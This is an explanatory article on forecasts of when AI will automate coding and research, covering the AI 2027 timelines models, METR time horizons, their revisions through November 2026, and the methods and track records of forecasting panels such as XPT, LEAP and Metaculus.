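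In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the estimate, which they produced with the forecasting company FutureSearch. Their milestone is a "superhuman coder". An AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments but need not choose them. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the date in two ways, both of which use a measure called the time horizon.

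### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon was several times longer, in line with METR's finding that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

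METR's 50% horizon doubled roughly every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024, a figure based on few data points. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, the doubling time was 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

The measure requires timing people on each task or estimating how long they would take. If METR overestimated the time for every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would still be right. If it overestimated long tasks more than short ones, progress would also look too fast. The times also depend on who does the tasks. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster.

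Lifland tried to correct for such differences. He thought a superhuman coder would need to do work that takes the best, highly motivated people six months, but on METR's scale he set the requirement at ten-year tasks. That twentyfold adjustment amounts to 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at his doubling time.

### Extending the trend

The first method calculates how many doublings separate the current horizon from the required one. Lifland and Jurkovic count a year as 2,000 working hours. Going from a 15-minute horizon to one of ten working years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half, which takes 10 doublings.

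Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed much less about how the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The table applies each assumption to a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Each doubling takes | Months to Jurkovic's requirement | Months to Lifland's requirement |
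|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29 | 37 |
| The same time | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more time than the last | 71 | 168 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They also assumed that AI systems would speed up AI research before the milestone. This helps explain why Lifland's median from the full simulation was August 2027, earlier than any date in his column of the table.

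### Seven gaps after a benchmark

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents can keep improving their scores. People typically scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with repeated attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they considered about the level of the best human. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

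A system that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic split the remaining distance into seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Each milestone includes the previous ones, so the gaps come one after another and their lengths can be added. The table gives medians and 80% intervals in months. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters.

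| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: projects that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity: codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops: vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects: several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
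| Specialization: the company's own projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

METR's data inform the estimate for the first gap and past price falls inform the sixth, but the estimate for the feedback gap is mostly judgement. Lifland guessed that losing automatic scores on RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work can be much harder to evaluate, and then by 10–50% because earlier milestones would have closed much of the gap. He used the language model o3-mini to calculate the resulting range, 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought looked about right. The FutureSearch forecasters were more worried about this gap. They pointed out that AI agents used RE-Bench's scoring function 25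 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

A missing breakthrough would fall under the "anything else" row. Lifland gave that row a median of 5.5 months, but he had no finished work to compare it with, just as there was none for the household robot's unsolved problem.

The simulation draws six of the gaps from lognormal distributions, which look like bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The two ends of each gap's 80% interval determine its distribution, and the median is the geometric mean of those ends. For Lifland's feedback gap, the median is √(0.8 × 45), or 6 months. The time-horizon gap comes from a separate simulation of required horizons and doubling times.

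In each run, the computer draws a saturation date and a length for each gap, then adds up the lengths. It then shortens the total to account for AI systems accelerating research along the way. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. They also assumed growth in computation would halve from 2029 if the milestone had not been reached by then. Lifland's median from this method was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

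### When the errors are shared

Adding the gaps requires an assumption about whether the errors in the estimates are correlated. Suppose only two gaps remain, and each is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 12 months, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the possible totals.

| | Second gap: 3 months | Second gap: 6 months | Second gap: 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First gap: 3 months** | 6 | 9 | 15 |
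| **First gap: 6 months** | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| **First gap: 12 months** | 15 | 18 | 24 |

If the errors are independent, all nine totals are equally likely, so 6 months and 24 months each have a 1 in 9 chance. But perhaps both gaps depend on the same skill, such as planning, so that both turn out easy or both hard. If the errors are completely shared, only the totals on the diagonal (6, 12 and 24) are possible, and each has a 1 in 3 chance. The two extremes become three times as likely, but the average total stays at 14 months.

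Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the errors in the gap estimates were positively correlated, somewhere between independent and completely shared. If the errors were completely shared, the lower and upper limits for the total would be the sums of Lifland's seven lower limits and seven upper limits, 6.3 and 295 months. If they were independent, a total as short as 6.3 months would be extremely unlikely, because all seven gaps would have to be easy at once. The chance of early arrival therefore depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured.

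### Criticism and corrections in 2025

The blogger titotal criticised the forecast's faster-than-exponential curve, its sensitivity to assumptions and the thin evidence for its gap estimates. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around December 2028. This is why, in the top row of the earlier table, the two requirements are only eight months apart even though they differ by a factor of 80. With a 5% reduction instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months.

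Lifland and Jurkovic included such a curve because the doubling time seemed to have fallen since 2024 and because, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one-day to two-day projects. They admitted that AI systems might differ. These reasons make faster growth plausible, but they don't support any particular rate.

In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, crediting Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. His median moved 18 months later for the trend method, to February 2029, and 15 months later for the gap method, to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the trend method's median and 8 to the gap method's. He also replaced the fixed chance of faster-than-exponential growth with one that rises as horizons lengthen.

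AI 2027 reported another error in its forecast in December 2025. For an AI speedup that rises from 1.1-fold at the start to 8.5-fold at the milestone, the model was meant to use 1.87-fold at the halfway point, but a coding mistake made it use 3.06-fold. This made the median forecast about nine months too early. AI 2027 also added a disclaimer that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which it describes as unavoidable because the evidence is so limited.

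Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes from the start. His overall median in April 2025, after considering factors outside the models, was 2030. Jurkovic's was 2028 and the FutureSearch group's was 2033.

### A new model and a new milestone

In December 2025, the team published a replacement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Its milestone, the automated coder, arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team used time horizons to estimate how much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, such a system would need.

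The required horizon remained a matter of opinion. In comments on an AI Futures Project post in spring 2026, Lifland explained why his median for the automated coder was November 2029 while Kokotajlo's was June 2028. He replaced Kokotajlo's inputs with his own, one at a time. A doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 moved the date to October 2028. Then requiring an 80% horizon of 125 years instead of one year moved it to December 2029. The second change would have added 31 months if the doubling time had stayed constant, but it added only 14 because growth speeds up in the model.

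Even one person's estimates can be unstable. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) first put their coding median near Kokotajlo's, then moved it close to Lifland's after examining their numbers more carefully.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, revenue and coding speed-up. Their favourite is coding speed-up, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. They subtract 1 from it, so that no help counts as zero, and assume the remainder grows exponentially.

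Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would move the date to about spring 2030, but that bound came from a METR study whose results METR itself considered too low. At the other extreme, a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4.

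The revenue method uses the fact that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computation companies use to serve customers.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three yardsticks gave him similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before choosing his own values.

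### Grading the scenario

The authors also compared *AI 2027* with what actually happened. They expressed the result as a pace, so if something predicted to take nine months took twelve, progress was at 75% of the predicted speed. They graded the 2025 predictions and found an overall pace of about 65%. The results varied widely, with AI companies' revenue at 80% of the prediction and the speed-up of AI research at only 17%.

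By August 2026, overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures the authors included and how they averaged them. They had left out some older predictions, so the two gradings are not fully comparable. The scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026. It had also put Chinese developers about six months behind, while one analysis put them four months behind. But China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and the authors' largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

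### The November 2026 update

Three months later METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration.

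Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives roughly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation gives about 1.1 at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.5 at the top.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either something unlikely had happened, or the model or METR's estimate was wrong. The team accepted METR's estimate as its most important evidence and looked for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusions.

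They now forecast when AI will become a superhuman researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This requires coding ability and "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run. They used several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
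| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from the few simulation runs that matched METR's estimate, so it relies on combinations of inputs originally considered improbable. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later. Several of the methods also share evidence, since they use Anthropic's data.

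All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table below shows how their medians have changed and which milestone each one refers to.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
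| April 2025 | Lifland, trend method | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, gap method | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, overall | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, trend method | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, gap method | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo, model | Automated coder | June 2028 |
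| Spring 2026 | Lifland, model | Automated coder | November 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Before METR's report | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last two rows come from a statement by Lifland that Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Both rows refer to the same milestone, so the three-year difference shows that Lifland changed his mind. Comparing Lifland's 2030 for a superhuman coder with his 2027 for a superhuman researcher would understate how far his views have moved since 2025, because a superhuman researcher is the harder milestone.

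### Objections to the new dates

Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks much of the evidence was available before METR's report. Outsiders cannot fully check the report because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, calling for far more concrete evidence, of better quality.

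The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computation for experiments is a likely cause. If so, the acceleration is weaker evidence of AI's contribution, and it would continue only as long as computation for experiments kept growing faster than before. Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data outside AI laboratories, and METR's report has no evidence about that.

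Naam tests the time horizon against work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long. A constant hundredfold error would delay the forecast by only about seven doublings, or two and a half years at 4.5 months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If growth stays slower than forecast, the delay will keep increasing.

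The end of 2027 is close enough for people to check the new forecast soon, but they may not agree on the result. A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that no company will ever choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so nobody can settle a dispute about whether the automated coder has arrived. A team member accepted the criticism but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on the same kind of hypothetical choice.

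## Forecasting panels and platforms: dated questions that can be scored

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and panels give each question a date and say what evidence will decide it before anyone makes a forecast. This makes it easier to settle arguments about whether a milestone has arrived. They then score the answers as the dates pass. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large exercises of this kind, including the 2022 tournament whose superforecasters disagreed with Cotra's inputs.

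### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how the superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent four months refining their forecasts in teams. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for its accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring on distant questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

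One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell the system from a person), expert questions in many fields, interview-level programming problems, and an Atari game learned in about 100 hours of play. Participants gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the date, and the institute reported the median of each. These medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120 for superforecasters, and 2029, 2046 and 2097 for experts.

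Discussion reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates by 38%. Among the AI specialists it rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one or two people could have caused the change. Individual opinions were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by 2072).

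By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 7.2% chance to the result that AI systems achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and experts had given it 25%. For QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, the figures were 20.1% and 43.5%. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics. But they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, with median forecasts that were 32 and 60 times too high.

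Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suit extrapolation. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and opinions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the early results are no guide to whose long-term forecasts to believe.

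### How LEAP recruits and what it asks

The institute's second exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 people, made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies and policy researchers, and accepted recommendations from those they invited. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

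Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the original list but 28% of those who answered the first survey. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which hardly changed the results.

Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and accurate forecasters can win more. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. When the answer is a quantity, panellists usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The table shows four summaries of the experts' answers about the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030.

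| Summary | Share of work hours |
|---|---|
| Median of the experts' 50% quantiles | 18% |
| Medians of their 25% and 75% quantiles | 9% and 28% |
| Middle half of their 50% quantiles | 9% to 30% |
| Middle half of all their curves pooled | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The second row shows how unsure a typical expert is, and the third shows how much experts disagree. The last row combines the two by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the probabilities. The variance of this pooled curve is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose one forecaster expects 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and another expects 30% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average variance is (16 + 144)/2 = 80 and the variance of the means is 100, so individual uncertainty accounts for 80/180, or 44%, of the total. It accounted for 53% on the work-hours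 question and about half across all such questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute can track changes in opinion by repeating a question, though the answer scale can make those changes hard to interpret. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts predict AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The scale is ordinal, so the size of that rise means little. The increase in the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely, from 38% to 53%, is more informative.

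### LEAP forecasts against outcomes

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several LEAP forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The table takes its revenue and work figures from Todd and its other two rows from the institute. Only the last row has a final outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far | Outcome divided by forecast |
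|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% | At least 2.4 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | 0.9, with over seven months left |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | 1.1, five months early |
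| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | 1.4 |

The table is biased towards underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but can't prove too high until the year is over. Even so, the coding forecast was far too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 33% at the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed in December 2025.

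Todd gives a different outcome for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the problem set. LEAP asked only about the hard problems. Todd's figure may come from the medium problems, since *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the best model's score in 2025 as 53% on those and 0% on the hard ones. It could also be a later score on the hard set, which has 15 problems according to a reader of the institute's post, because eight correct answers would be 53%. Todd's figure therefore need not conflict with the institute's 33%, but 33% is safer to compare with the forecast because the institute says the question will resolve to at least that.

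The ratio is also less impressive because there were only 15 problems. According to the same reader, the leading models had each solved one when the survey took place, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two. The standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is about 12 percentage points, and the best score on any set tends to include some luck.

The time-horizon forecasts suggest why panellists were too cautious. They knew that the horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, so their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. That matches the trend since 2019, but the horizon had been doubling much faster since 2024. At Lifland and Jurkovic's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the horizon would have reached about 5.5 hours. Todd, who forecast six hours, says that in early 2025 he often set his estimates halfway between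 the older and faster trends because he didn't know which would continue. He had also thought too little about ratios. When a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

The error in the last row may come partly from the measurement. LEAP had told panellists, based on an early version of a study, that AI assisted 2% of work hours. A later version put the share at 1.6% to 6.6% in November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected the share to double would have answered 4% with the first baseline and about 8% with the second. The outcome of 5.7% also lies within the revised range for the year before.

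Some outcomes can be disputed despite detailed rules. LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its verdict in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but a fixed human baseline doesn't show how the same people would perform today.

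### The AI 2025 survey

Another group, the 413 people who forecast 2025's AI progress for the AI 2025 survey, did better at predicting benchmark scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast, the median of their individual medians, was about right on these scores, but that they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

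The contrast with LEAP may be partly due to differences between the participants. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its forecasters roughly as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and fear its consequences. Such people probably follow benchmarks closely, and 275 of them answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model. The questions also covered different benchmarks from LEAP's, so the results do not show that these forecasters were better than LEAP's experts in general.

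The participants' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project says that, taken naively, their success in predicting benchmark results suggests AI is on track for that date. But participants who expected such AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Accuracy over one year therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term forecast, much as in the 2022 tournament. Participants could extend existing benchmark trends for a year without deciding whether human-level AI requires a breakthrough.

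### Metaculus and a straight line in logarithmic time

Anyone can answer questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and revise their answers at any time. For a question about a date, a user draws a probability curve along a calendar and can leave some probability for dates beyond its end. Metaculus combines the users' curves, giving recent forecasts more weight, and reports the date by which the combined curve gives a 50% probability. For yes-or-no questions, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes the main figure as a median weighted by recency. The weighting matters because some users never update their answers.

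Metaculus has also calculated a second figure, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. Pushing the result towards the extremes makes sense if people hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and separate facts lead each of them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both facts could multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would still be right.

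Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, gave probabilities for fixed years instead. In January 2023 its members forecast when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts. A reader who plotted their estimates against the logarithm of the number of years after 2022 found that they lay close to a straight line:

probability by year y = ½ log₁₀(y − 2022) − 0.15

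| Year | Samotsvety's combined forecast | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 30% |
| 2050 | 63% | 57% |
| 2100 | 81% | 80% |

On this line, each doubling of the time since 2022 adds about 15 percentage points, so the four years from 2026 to 2030 add as much as the 50 years from 2072 to 2122. The line is only an approximation, since it starts below zero and passes 100% around 2222. Still, it shows that these forecasters treated an increase in delay from 10 to 20 years much like an increase from 50 to 100.

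A forecast of this shape should move later as time passes without the system arriving. The line gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2042. If the system has not arrived by 2026 and the forecaster has learnt nothing else, she should remove that 15% and scale up the rest to total 100%, which moves her median to 2050. Forecasters who have moved their dates earlier since 2023 must therefore have judged that new evidence about AI outweighed this effect.

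### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But it had asked the experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

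Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her average expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, but her median expected share is 10%. Neither equals her probability of 20%. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability, so the answers are hard to interpret even when they are labelled correctly.

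One of the report's authors defended the question by arguing that a future vote gives the institute something to score, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. The institute still corrected the wording by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The post had also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes, which might lead respondents to treat substantial progress as the minimum. The author replied that people who expected less could still choose that scenario as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level.

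### Percentages, odds and "three times as fast"

The same post describes a 2023 study in which the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

Chances below 1% are awkward to express as percentages but easy to state as "1 in X". The examples may also have drawn answers towards rare events, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The LEAP author considered this a problem of measuring very low probabilities, not evidence about wording in general. It is therefore less relevant to a median date than to forecasts of very early arrival, which often involve small probabilities.

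Forecasters can also disagree about what a ratio implies. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. This meant that effective computation would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

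"Threefold" refers to the rate of growth on a logarithmic scale. If effective computation had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. Matching that in two years would require a thousandfold increase each year, which is ten cubed. METR defined the term carefully, but participants' written reasons showed that they still interpreted it differently. Experts generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were divided.

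The two groups also forecast extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Asking them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The groups may have imagined different worlds under the same assumption, though superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants.

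### Why the AGI dates differ

In spring 2026 LEAP asked for the chance that most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the date if they did. Metaculus has two older questions about general AI. The table gives the medians from Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak version | One system passes a Turing test and tests of language, school mathematics and game playing | August 2028 |
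| Metaculus, strong version | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate, whereas a system could pass Metaculus's tests and still be a poor lawyer. However, the strong Metaculus question requires physical skill and LEAP's does not, so LEAP's definition is not stricter in every respect.

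Forecasts also depend on who is answering, as the 2022 tournament shows. Its definition of advanced AI was harder to meet than the weak Metaculus version and easier than the strong one. In October 2022, Metaculus users expected the weak version to be met in 2028 and the strong one in 2040. If the tournament's superforecasters had agreed with them, their date would have fallen between the two, but it was 2060. The difference in definitions cannot explain that gap of at least 20 years.

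LEAP's date also leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance by 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures and so corresponds to about 2057. That date is more comparable to the Metaculus dates, but it is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

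## Counting the breakthroughs still missing

Forecasters can name a date for human-level AI without deciding how many discoveries it still needs, but some people start with the discoveries. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, jokingly estimated the genius and resources it would take. Markoff (2011), in an obituary for the New York Times, quotes him as saying that a thinking machine would need "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and gives a longer list of 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Both accounts were written later, so McCarthy's exact words are uncertain, and he may have told the joke in several versions.

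The joke separates insight from grind, as Armstrong and Sotala later did. The grind is easy to check. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, and AI companies have spent far more than a tenth of that, even after adjusting for inflation. Nobody can count the Einsteins, and the decimal in 1.8 is meant to mock attempts to do so.

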